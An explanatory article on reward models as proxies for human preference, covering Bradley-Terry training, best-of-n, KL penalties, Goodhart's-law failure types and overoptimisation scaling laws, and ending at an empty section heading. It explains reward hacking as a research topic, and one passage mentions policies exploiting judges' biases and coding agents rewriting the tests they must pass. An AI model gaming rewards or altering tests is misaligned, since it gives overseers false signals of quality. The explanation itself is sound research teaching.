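# Reward models as imperfect proxies for human preference: scaling, failure outside the training data, and the limits of image-quality scorers

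## What is a reward model, and how is it used?

A reward model is a neural network that scores an output, such as a written answer or a picture, to predict how much people would like it. Developers train it on a finite set of human choices, then use its scores to steer a second system, the policy, which produces the text or images. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, and image generators now depend on it too. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) applies it, alongside other rewards, to two leading open image models, FLUX.2 dev and Ideogram 4. A reward model that scores an image, usually together with its text prompt, is called an image-quality scorer.

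### Learning a score from choices

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer or a good picture, but people can usually recognise one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) based a training method on this ability in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip came closer to the desired behaviour. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do backflips, a behaviour for which the researchers had no hand-written reward. Developers of image generators have the same difficulty. They want more beautiful pictures, better composition and more expressive lighting, but no loss function expresses this "true reward", so they optimise measurable substitutes, as McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026) point out in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training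 of Text-to-Image Models*.

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each consisting of two outputs for the same prompt and a record of which one a person preferred. Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons instead of absolute scores because the comparisons were much more consistent. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues released an influential early text dataset of 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Image companies can gather pairs from ordinary use. Midjourney offers several pictures for each prompt, and companies of this kind train on which one the user selected, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

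A preference pair records only that one output was judged better than another, and both may have been poor. People also disagree about which is better. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers carefully and stayed in close contact with them, but the labellers agreed with the researchers on only about 77 per cent of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other on about 73 per cent. A reward model that correctly predicts three in four choices on data like this does about as well as a person would.

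To turn choices into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952. It gives every item a positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength. If the strength of an item is the exponential of its score r, the rule becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Suppose one picture scores 1.2 and another 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose the first picture 73 times in 100. Chess ratings work on the same principle: the gap between two players' Elo points gives an estimate of who will win.

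Training starts from a network that can already process the material. Stiennon and colleagues took a language model that they had trained to summarise and added a layer that outputs a single number. They then adjusted the whole network to reduce, on average over the preference pairs, the loss

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

For the two pictures above, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first and 1.31 if they chose the second. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the score gap equals the probability the model gave to the choice the person didn't make, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so wrong predictions change the model most. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same loss for images, with a prompt, a preferred image and a rejected image in each training example.

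The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would have given the same 0.73. Both outputs in a pair share a prompt, so adding a different constant for each prompt would not change the fit to the data either. A score of 1.2 for a picture of a cat and 0.9 for a picture of a harbour therefore do not by themselves show that people would like the cat better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the training as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against treating the raw score as an absolute measure. Researchers who need a fixed zero choose one afterwards. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set the average score of the untrained policy's outputs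 to 0, so a negative score on their graphs means worse than at the start.

The Bradley-Terry model also simplifies how people choose. It implies that a wide enough gap in scores makes the choice nearly certain, but human raters make mistakes at some steady rate even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10 per cent chance that the person had answered at random. A harder limitation is that the reward model has to combine everything raters care about into one score per output, which Lambert regards as a compression even in the best case. One person judging a picture may care about its colours, its anatomy and whether it contains the three dogs in the prompt, and another may weigh these differently.

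### Selecting and training

The simplest way to use a reward model's scores is best-of-n, which generates n outputs for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that for WebGPT, a question-answering model that could browse the web, picking the best of 64 answers beat the version trained by reinforcement learning, though it required generating 64 answers each time. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the selected output scores higher than a single ordinary output at most n/(n+1) of the time. This is because the ordinary output and the n candidates are all equally likely to have the highest score. For n = 16, the limit is already 94 per cent.

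During reinforcement learning, the policy produces outputs for a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. This cycle repeats many times. Collecting preference pairs, fitting a reward model and optimising a policy against it are together called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. For language models, RLHF is now one part of a longer post-training process, which according to Lambert also includes imitation of good examples and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

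Developers rarely maximise the score alone. The usual objective is

average score − β × KL divergence

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point and β sets the price of moving. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for this penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps the outputs from becoming too different from those the reward model saw in training. The exact solution is simple to describe: multiply the starting probability of each output by exp(score/β), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. An arbitrary constant in the scores cancels in the rescaling, but the price β matters a great deal. Take two outputs whose scores differ by one point. With β = 1, the optimum shifts the odds between them by a factor of 2.7. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and any mistake in the scores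 is magnified just as much as any real difference in quality.

### How much optimisation?

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning both apply optimisation pressure, which is usually measured by KL divergence. This is calculated by sampling outputs from the optimised policy, finding how many times more likely each has become than it was under the original policy, and averaging the logarithms of those ratios. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For example, a filter that accepts only outputs from some favoured tenth of what the original policy produces gives a KL divergence of log 10, or about 2.3 nats.

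For best-of-n there is a standard formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

If all the outputs the policy could produce are ranked by score, each has a position u, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to land at any position, while the highest-scoring of n draws lands at position u with density n × u^(n−1). Best-of-n therefore makes an output at that position n × u^(n−1) times as likely as a single draw does. The average logarithm of this factor over the outputs best-of-n selects is log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 16 this is about 1.8 nats, the same as for a filter that keeps roughly one output in six. For n = 1,000 it is about 5.9 nats, equivalent to keeping roughly one in 370.

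Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is an upper bound. If a policy can produce only two outputs, each half the time, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The error is small when the n outputs are unlikely to include duplicates, as is normal for long texts and images. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to continuous outputs, including images.

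Best-of-n changes a model's output distribution slowly, because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. It can make no output more than n times as likely as before. Reinforcement learning has no such cap, since each update starts from the policy produced by the last one. In OpenAI's early work on summaries and similar tasks, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before true quality began to decline, and best-of-n would need an n of around 60,000 to get that far. KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods, though it is a fair one within a single method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, partly because a policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward.

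### How an image generator works

Most image generators are diffusion models or the closely related flow models. *Image Generation Models* (2026) explains the flow version step by step. Training mixes a real picture with random noise in a random proportion, and the network learns to predict the direction from the noise to the picture. To make a new image, the sampler starts with pure noise. At each step, the network takes in the current noisy image, the noise level and a numerical encoding of the prompt, and predicts a direction. The sampler moves the image a short way in that direction and repeats the process. McAllister and colleagues used 40 such steps in their training runs. Broad layout appears first and fine detail last. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that diffusion and flow models describe the same underlying process, which gradually transforms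 noise into data.

A different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt, so best-of-n for images means drawing n noise samples and keeping the highest-scoring picture. Reinforcement learning changes the directions that the network returns so that more starting noises lead to high-scoring pictures. Image generators can also be trained more directly. An image-quality scorer is usually a differentiable network, so one can calculate how a small change to each pixel would raise the score and use this to update the generator's weights. This is harder with language models because text is made of discrete units.

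### Proxy reward, gold reward and Goodhart's law

Optimisation raises the proxy reward, which is the score from the learned reward model. The gold reward is the true objective, or whatever an experiment uses in its place. Asking people to judge every output at every stage of training would cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels. This let them measure both rewards at any point.

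Human judgement is itself an imperfect proxy for what developers care about. OpenAI mentions this problem briefly and sets it aside. Stiennon and colleagues took it more seriously because labellers in an earlier project had given high marks to summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. A reward model can therefore fail either by predicting people's choices incorrectly or by correctly predicting choices that don't reflect what developers care about.

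Goodhart's law is the adage "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation in 1975 about British monetary policy, where statistical regularities broke down once the authorities tried to use them for control. Reward models are exposed to the same effect. A scorer may agree well with people on ordinary pictures, but best-of-n and reinforcement learning both favour pictures with unusually high scores, and a picture can score that high because it is good or because the scorer overrates it. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls.

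Reward hacking is behaviour that earns proxy reward without the quality the reward is meant to measure. McAllister and colleagues give the example of a reward for legible lettering in pictures. This reward does not measure the rest of the image, which may get worse as the lettering improves. Developers now plan for such behaviour. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* examines the best model from a first round of training for reward hacks, designs additional rewards against the ones it finds, and trains a second model with them.

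## Why do reward models fail outside their training data?

Preference pairs usually come from a policy before it is optimised, so they record people's choices among fairly ordinary outputs. Optimisation favours high-scoring outputs, many of which are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the examples the reward model was trained on. The scores can be wrong for these outputs for several reasons, some of which only waste effort while others make the outputs worse. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial failures.

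### Selection on noise

Every scorer makes some errors unrelated to quality, so picking the highest-scoring output selects partly for quality and partly for errors that happened to raise the score. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart, after regression to the mean.

Gao and colleagues give a formula for it. Let the proxy reward be the gold reward X plus an independent error Z, with both normally distributed. Then the average gold reward among outputs with proxy score p is

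E[gold | proxy = p] = E[X] + (p − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Suppose both averages are 0, the variance of the gold reward is 1 and the variance of the error is 0.5. The fraction is then 1/1.5, or two thirds, so an output with a proxy score of 3 has, on average, a gold reward of 2 and an error of 1. With the same variances, the best of 16 outputs by proxy score has an average proxy score of about 2.16 and an average gold reward of 1.44. For the best of 1,000, these averages rise to 3.97 and 2.65. Going from 16 outputs to 1,000 nearly doubles the gap between proxy and gold, but the chosen output is still much better by the gold reward.

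Noise of this kind cannot make the gold reward fall. The fraction is positive whenever quality varies, so a higher proxy score always predicts a higher gold reward. Heavy noise only slows the improvement. Gao and colleagues show that nearly the same formula holds if the error is not normally distributed but stays within narrow limits. In their experiments the gold reward did eventually fall, so they concluded that either the noise did not meet these assumptions or something other than noise caused the fall.

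Manheim and Garrabrant call this type the most fundamental because no inexact measure can avoid it. But *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of reasoning agents, treats it as the easiest to beat because Bayesian reasoning corrects for it. In the example above, a developer who knew the two variances could correct the scores by multiplying each by two thirds. The order of the outputs would not change, and the highest-scoring one would still be the best choice. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post, questions whether Goodhart's original law was about this effect.

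### Extrapolation

A feature may correlate with quality in the training data only because the data cover a limited range. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model will learn to score longer answers higher at any length, and optimisation will push answers past the point where extra length improves them. The researchers had seen policies produce very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

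An image-quality scorer can fit its training data closely and still fail outside it. Suppose a picture's true quality is 2s − s², where s is its colour saturation, from 0 for a grey picture to 2 for the most vivid picture possible. Quality rises until s = 1 and then falls. The training pictures all lie between 0 and 0.5, where the curve is almost straight, and the scorer has learned the line 1.5s. Within that range its error is never more than 0.07, and it ranks every pair of pictures correctly. At s = 1 it gives a score of 1.5 to a picture whose quality is 1. At s = 2 it gives its highest possible score, 3, to a picture no better than the grey one.

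This is extremal Goodhart, which Manheim and Garrabrant say can happen in two ways. The learned relationship may be too simple, like the straight line above, with missing terms too small to notice in the observed range. Or the relationship itself may change at some point. In their example, a wind gauge reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for, so even a perfect fit to its ordinary readings would not help at higher speeds.

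Unlike noise, extrapolation can reverse the relation between score and quality. Gao and colleagues expected it to be the main reason the gold reward fell in their experiments. It is also harder to anticipate. *Embedded Agency* compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and warns that behaviour may change sharply with little or no notice. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) describes the same process in current systems: strong optimisation moves the policy into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covered, where superficial features, such as wordiness in text and high-contrast artefacts in images, dominate the score.

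### Correlation without causation

A feature can also mislead a reward model while staying within its ordinary range. In another example about answer length, Gao and colleagues suppose that informative answers are both longer and better. Length then predicts quality without causing it. A reward model may learn to reward length, and a policy can earn that reward by adding words without adding information. The resulting answers need not be abnormally long. Similarly, if skilled photographers often blur their backgrounds, a scorer may learn to reward blur, and a generator that blurs every background will score higher even if its composition is no better.

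Manheim and Garrabrant call this causal Goodhart and say it depends on intervention. Selecting existing photographs by their blur still tends to find skilled photographers' work, because selection doesn't change what causes the correlation, whereas adding blur to a photograph breaks the correlation. Best-of-n resembles selection, since it draws every candidate from the original policy. Reinforcement learning is closer to intervention because it changes how the policy makes its outputs, and it can strengthen blur alone.

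On its own, this mechanism should leave the gold reward unchanged. Gao and colleagues expected its effect to look much like that of noise in their measurements, with the proxy reward rising and part of that rise not reflecting better quality. If large amounts of the feature also reduce quality, the failure becomes one of extrapolation.

### Manipulation

The adversarial type involves a second party with its own goal. In a story that Manheim and Garrabrant retell with some doubt about its truth, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. A policy would do something comparable if it learned how its evaluator gives scores and produced outputs designed to mislead that evaluator.

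In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to use manipulative strategies and warned that their results might not hold for stronger models. Wang and colleagues now treat manipulation as an established category that includes policies that exploit a judge's biases and coding agents that rewrite the tests they are supposed to pass.

An ordinary image generator does not plan in this way, but training can still find pixel patterns that raise the score and look like sabotage, because it follows the scorer's gradient. By Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, this is an extremal failure rather than an adversarial one, since the generator has no goal that conflicts with the developer's. The distinction is not always so clear. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category, and that it refers to agents while the other categories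 are statistical.

### Many scorers fit the same comparisons

Extrapolation and false correlation are possible because the training data do not determine which scorer is right. Many scorers fit the same preference pairs about equally well but score other examples differently, a problem called underspecification.

In the saturation example, the true curve 2s − s² and the straight line 1.5s rank every pair of training pictures the same way and give only slightly different win probabilities. The largest difference is for a grey picture against one with s = 0.25, where under the Bradley-Terry model the curve gives the more colourful picture a 60.8 per cent chance of winning and the line gives it 59.3 per cent. A developer would need over 4,000 comparisons of that kind to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence. A single comparison between s = 1 and s = 2 would be far more informative, because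 the line gives the garish picture an 82 per cent chance of winning and the curve gives it only 27 per cent. But the unoptimised policy never produces such pictures, so nobody compares them.

Even if the scorer's errors outside the training data are random, they don't cancel out under optimisation, because optimisation favours the outputs that the scorer overrates. Suppose ordinary pictures have a quality of 1 and the scorer judges them accurately. Another 1,000 strange styles all have a quality of −1, and the scorer's errors on them are random, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The highest-scoring style will then typically score about 5.5. A policy trained to maximise the score will adopt that style, and quality will drop from 1 to −1. Unlike the noise in the first example, these errors are larger where quality is lower, which is enough to make the gold reward fall.

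Researchers usually judge a learned reward by the policy trained alongside it. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, by McKinney, Duan and colleagues, shows that a reward can pass this test and still fail to train a new policy from scratch. A plausible explanation is that the new policy produces outputs the old one never did, so nobody had corrected the reward model on them.

### Why a low error rate is not enough

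A scorer with a very small average error can still lead to a very poor policy. Regret measures how far the trained policy falls short of the best available policy in gold reward.

Suppose a prompt has 100,000 possible outputs, all equally likely under the original policy. All but one have a gold reward of 0, and the scorer correctly gives them 0. The remaining output is unusable, with a gold reward of −10, but the scorer gives it +10. The scorer's average error is 0.0002, and a test set of 10,000 random pairs has about an 82 per cent chance of not containing the bad output. Yet a policy that only maximises the score will produce that output every time, with a regret of 10.

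The penalty on KL divergence helps only if it is strong enough. With a coefficient of β = 1, the bad output's share under the optimal policy rises from 0.001 per cent to 18 per cent. With β = 0.5, it exceeds 99.9 per cent. Best-of-n is much safer here because it can make an output at most n times as likely. With n = 16, the bad output appears at most 0.016 per cent of the time. More generally, the average size of the scorer's errors under best-of-n is at most n times the average under the original policy.

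The same problem appears in statistical theory. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a result by Zhu and colleagues (2023) for rewards that are a weighted sum of known features. The standard way of fitting such a reward to Bradley-Terry comparisons converges on the correct reward as data accumulate, but a policy trained on the fitted reward can still fail. Training on a pessimistic version, which lowers scores where the data leave them uncertain, succeeds if the comparisons cover the relevant outputs well enough. A neural scorer also has to learn its features from the data, so it can be wrong in more ways.

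### Omitted features

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study what happens when the proxy leaves out something people care about. In their model, the world has several attributes, and people always want more of each, but limited resources restrict how much of everything is possible at once. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes, and a machine optimises it for as long as it can.

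Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four values, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. The table shows one possible path, on which the two attributes the proxy counts stay equal to each other, and so do the two it omits.

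| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| Best balance | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Trading diversity for revenue is worthwhile at first, because the system has little revenue and plenty of diversity. Later the system loses more than it gains, even though the proxy rises throughout.

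Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because the machine can trade whatever remains of it for more of a measured one. Their main theorem gives two conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings utility below any given level, whatever optimisation method the machine uses. First, moving far enough in any direction must make the world either impossible or undesirable, as happens when each attribute brings diminishing returns or requires giving up more and more of the others. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low.

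A real reward model only partly fits this account. It takes in the whole output, so it omits nothing outright, but a feature that barely affects the score is nearly as vulnerable as one that is missing. Wang and colleagues argue that reducing many human concerns to one number always creates such blind spots. The resource constraint applies less obviously, because more vivid colours don't use up anything an image needs for correct hands. A limit on KL divergence does create some competition, since any divergence used on colour is unavailable for anatomy. The unlimited loss is the least realistic part, because an image can only be so bad and developers stop training at some point. The pattern of an early gain followed by a loss still carries over.

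The theorem also assumes that the proxy stays fixed and that the machine can change the omitted attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the machine holds those attributes constant, a suitably chosen proxy matches true utility exactly, so raising the proxy also raises true utility. People can also increase true utility by regularly replacing the proxy with one that covers the attributes that matter most at that moment, provided that the machine makes changes slowly and doesn't waste resources.

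### Why unhackable proxies are rare

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask whether an imperfect proxy can ever be completely safe to optimise. They call a proxy hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If a proxy is unhackable, increasing expected proxy reward can never lower expected true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with one point of true reward for each. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot follows a fixed plan, because any plan with a higher proxy reward than another has a true reward at least as high.

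This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. For example, a robot that always cleans only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and also cleans the attic nine times in ten, earns a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9. The proxy ranks the first robot higher, even though the second earns more true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens almost always. If the available policies include all random ones, a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally. The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. Small changes to the action probabilities can shift these frequencies in every direction, and two different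 weighted sums will disagree about whether some of those shifts are improvements. Restricting the policies to those that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or nearly deterministic, does not change the result. But for any finite list of policies that do not all behave alike, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward.

The negative result applies to language models and image generators, because they sample their outputs at random and training adjusts the probabilities in small steps. A developer who chooses among ten saved versions of a policy has a finite list, but the theorem shows only that a safe proxy exists for that list, not that the trained reward model is one.

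Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, including policies that training would never reach. The definition also covers cases where the proxy underrates an excellent policy, which are mostly harmless. For example, a dishwashing robot might get no reward for solving climate change, but it is very unlikely to discover how. A hackable proxy may therefore never be hacked in practice. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), who built faulty proxies by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

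*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* explains geometrically how training on a hackable proxy can end up lowering the gold reward. For example, let x be how well a picture matches its prompt, with a maximum of 1, and let y be excess saturation. The gold reward is 2x − y and the proxy is 2x + y. Starting from zero, the steepest way to raise the proxy is to increase x twice as fast as y. This also raises the gold reward, which reaches 1.5 when x = 1 and y = 0.5. Since x can't go any higher, the proxy can then rise only by increasing y, which lowers the gold reward until it is back at zero when y = 2. The gold reward falls because x, which both rewards favor, has reached its limit, even though the proxy itself hasn't changed.

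Later researchers have adopted a looser definition of reward hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) considers proxies that correlate with the true reward under a base policy, and counts a policy as reward hacking only if optimisation leaves it with less true reward than the base policy had. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also uses this definition, and describes it as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. This definition is closer to what a developer wants to know, but it misses some real losses. If a policy's true reward rises well above the base policy's and then falls by half the gain, the policy is overoptimised but does not count as reward hacking.

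### Rare, enormous errors

A limit on KL divergence is supposed to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy reward as true quality plus an error, and show that whether the limit works depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t, and light-tailed otherwise, as with the normal distribution.

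When a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach a very high average score while barely moving from where it started. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. A policy that produces errors above 1,000 one time in a hundred adds at least 10 points to its average score, with a KL divergence from the original policy of about 0.15 nats. If it instead produces errors above a million one time in 100,000, it still adds at least 10 points, but the divergence falls to about 0.0003 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed score, any target and any divergence limit above zero, some policy exceeds the target within the limit. If true quality is light-tailed, such a small divergence can barely improve it, however high the score, an outcome they call catastrophic Goodhart. If the error is normally distributed, raising its average by 10 standard deviations requires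 a divergence of at least 50 nats.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty makes quality rise without limit. Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors differ in a similar way if one discards all outputs below a score threshold and keeps raising that threshold. With normal distributions, a high score most likely comes from a good output with a moderate error in its favor, such as the gold reward of 2 and the luck of 1 in the first example, whereas with a heavy-tailed error it most likely comes from an average output with a very large error.

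El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, find a similar dependence on tails. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal determines which form applies.

These theorems leave open how heavy the tails of actual reward models' scores are. Kwa and colleagues examined two open text reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. Most of the distributions looked light-tailed, but the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues then searched directly for text with extreme scores. The best result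 scored only about two points above the chat model's average and was extremely improbable. A policy that produced it 1 per cent of the time would incur over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02 points.

Catastrophic Goodhart therefore looks unlikely for these two models, although no search can cover every possible text. The theorem also shows only that the bad policies exist, and training may not find them. A developer can rule them out by capping the score, but a cap doesn't prevent extrapolation errors. The saturation scorer never gave more than 3 points and still gave the worst pictures its highest scores.

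Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall under optimisation, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are not independent. They construct a scorer whose errors average zero at every level of quality but vary widely for ordinary outputs and vanish for exceptional ones. However high the required score, the outputs that reach it are ordinary ones with large errors, so expected quality stops improving. With the strange picture styles described earlier, the large errors belong to outputs that are worse than ordinary, so quality falls. Kwa and colleagues leave open two other explanations for Gao's result. A stronger search might find heavy tails in the open models, or OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier-tailed errors than the open ones.

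## How does quality change as optimisation continues?

Quality usually rises at first, levels off and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps climbing. Stiennon and colleagues observed this pattern in 2020. They trained summarising policies to different degrees against an early version of their reward model, so that some barely changed and one ended about 250 nats from its starting point. Labellers then compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. The summaries improved with light optimisation but got worse with more, even though the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually, its scores became negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

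Measuring a few policies is enough to show that quality peaks, but finding out what determines where it peaks takes far more measurements than researchers could afford to collect from human judges.

### Replacing the human judge

Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It came from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model trained to follow instructions. The researchers produced 100,000 comparisons by taking pairs of answers to the same prompt and always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back 10 per cent for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They left out two smaller proxies that had scored close to chance.

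They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, both by best-of-n and by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty. They scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1, so a gold reward of 1 means one standard deviation above the starting average.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the one that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest was a sponge, which is correct (proxy score 0.23, gold score 0.48). The top answer of 100 was about a tornado (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34). The top answer of 30,000 described a pothole (proxy 0.95, gold 0.55), so even the gold model scored a wrong answer above the right one. Scores for single prompts fluctuate like this, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

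### The two laws

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted the average gold reward:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b log d)

The coefficients a and b depend on the method and on the proxy. Roughly, a sets how fast quality improves at the start and b sets how quickly the improvement wears off. The researchers attribute b mainly to extrapolation beyond the training data. The proxy reward has a steeper slope than a, and they attribute this gap to noise.

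The square root has a mathematical explanation. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, study what happens when each output's probability is multiplied by exp(t × score), which is the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective with t = 1/β. For small t, average quality changes in proportion to t, but KL divergence grows in proportion to t². Quality therefore changes in proportion to the square root of the divergence:

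gain ≈ √2 × Cov(quality, score) / SD(score) × √KL

If score and quality have a correlation of 0.5 and quality has a standard deviation of 1, the first 0.02 nats of KL divergence raise average quality by about 0.1. The next term in the expansion is proportional to the KL divergence itself, so the expansion has the same form as the best-of-n law. Any proxy that correlates with quality should therefore produce an initial rise roughly proportional to √KL. Less predictably, two terms were still enough to describe the change in quality several nats from the start in Gao's experiment.

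The reinforcement learning law can't be exact near d = 0, because its slope there is infinite. Gao and colleagues tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which makes the slope finite, but the new formula was much worse at predicting distant points.

### Where the peak lies

For best-of-n, the slope of gold reward with respect to d is a − 2bd. It reaches zero at

d = a/2b

where the KL divergence is a²/4b² and the gold reward is a²/4b. Beyond that point quality falls, and at four times the peak's KL divergence it is back where it started.

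For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b log d − b, so the peak is at

d = exp(a/b − 1)

and the gold reward there is b × exp(a/b − 1). Quality returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

The following table uses made-up coefficients for best-of-n, with a = 1 and two values of b.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward, b = 0.2 | Gold reward, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
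| 16 | 1.8 | 0.99 | 1.17 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.25 | 1.84 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 | 2.16 |
| about 200 billion | 25.0 | 0.00 | 2.50 |

With b = 0.2, the peak is at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 candidates. Halving b moves the peak to 25 nats, or about 200 billion candidates, and doubles its height. Any positive b produces a peak, because the KL term eventually outgrows its square root. But a good enough proxy can make best-of-n safe in practice, because the peak lies beyond the number of candidates anyone will generate for one prompt. Most of the gain also comes early. With b = 0.2, the best of 16 achieves 79 per cent of the maximum improvement.

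Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from its starting point, and the distance at which quality peaks is very sensitive to the coefficients. If a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, the peak is at about 55 nats. Reducing b by a tenth, to 0.27, moves it to about 106 nats. A small error in estimating b could therefore make a developer stop far too early or far too late.

### Testing the prediction

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results accurately. This is better evidence than a good fit to existing data, because the new results could have contradicted the formula. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the coefficients to the early part of each run and tested the predictions on the later part, but they had already seen the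 later data when they chose the formula.

They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward. It grows roughly in proportion to d, and their fits underestimated it at large distances. Developers normally see only the proxy reward, and its steady rise doesn't show them when the gold reward starts to fall.

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning look more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward instead of KL divergence. Reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between the two rewards but reaches a higher gold peak. Similarly, Stiennon's human judges found summaries from the two methods about equally good at the same average proxy reward.

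### Proxy size and training data

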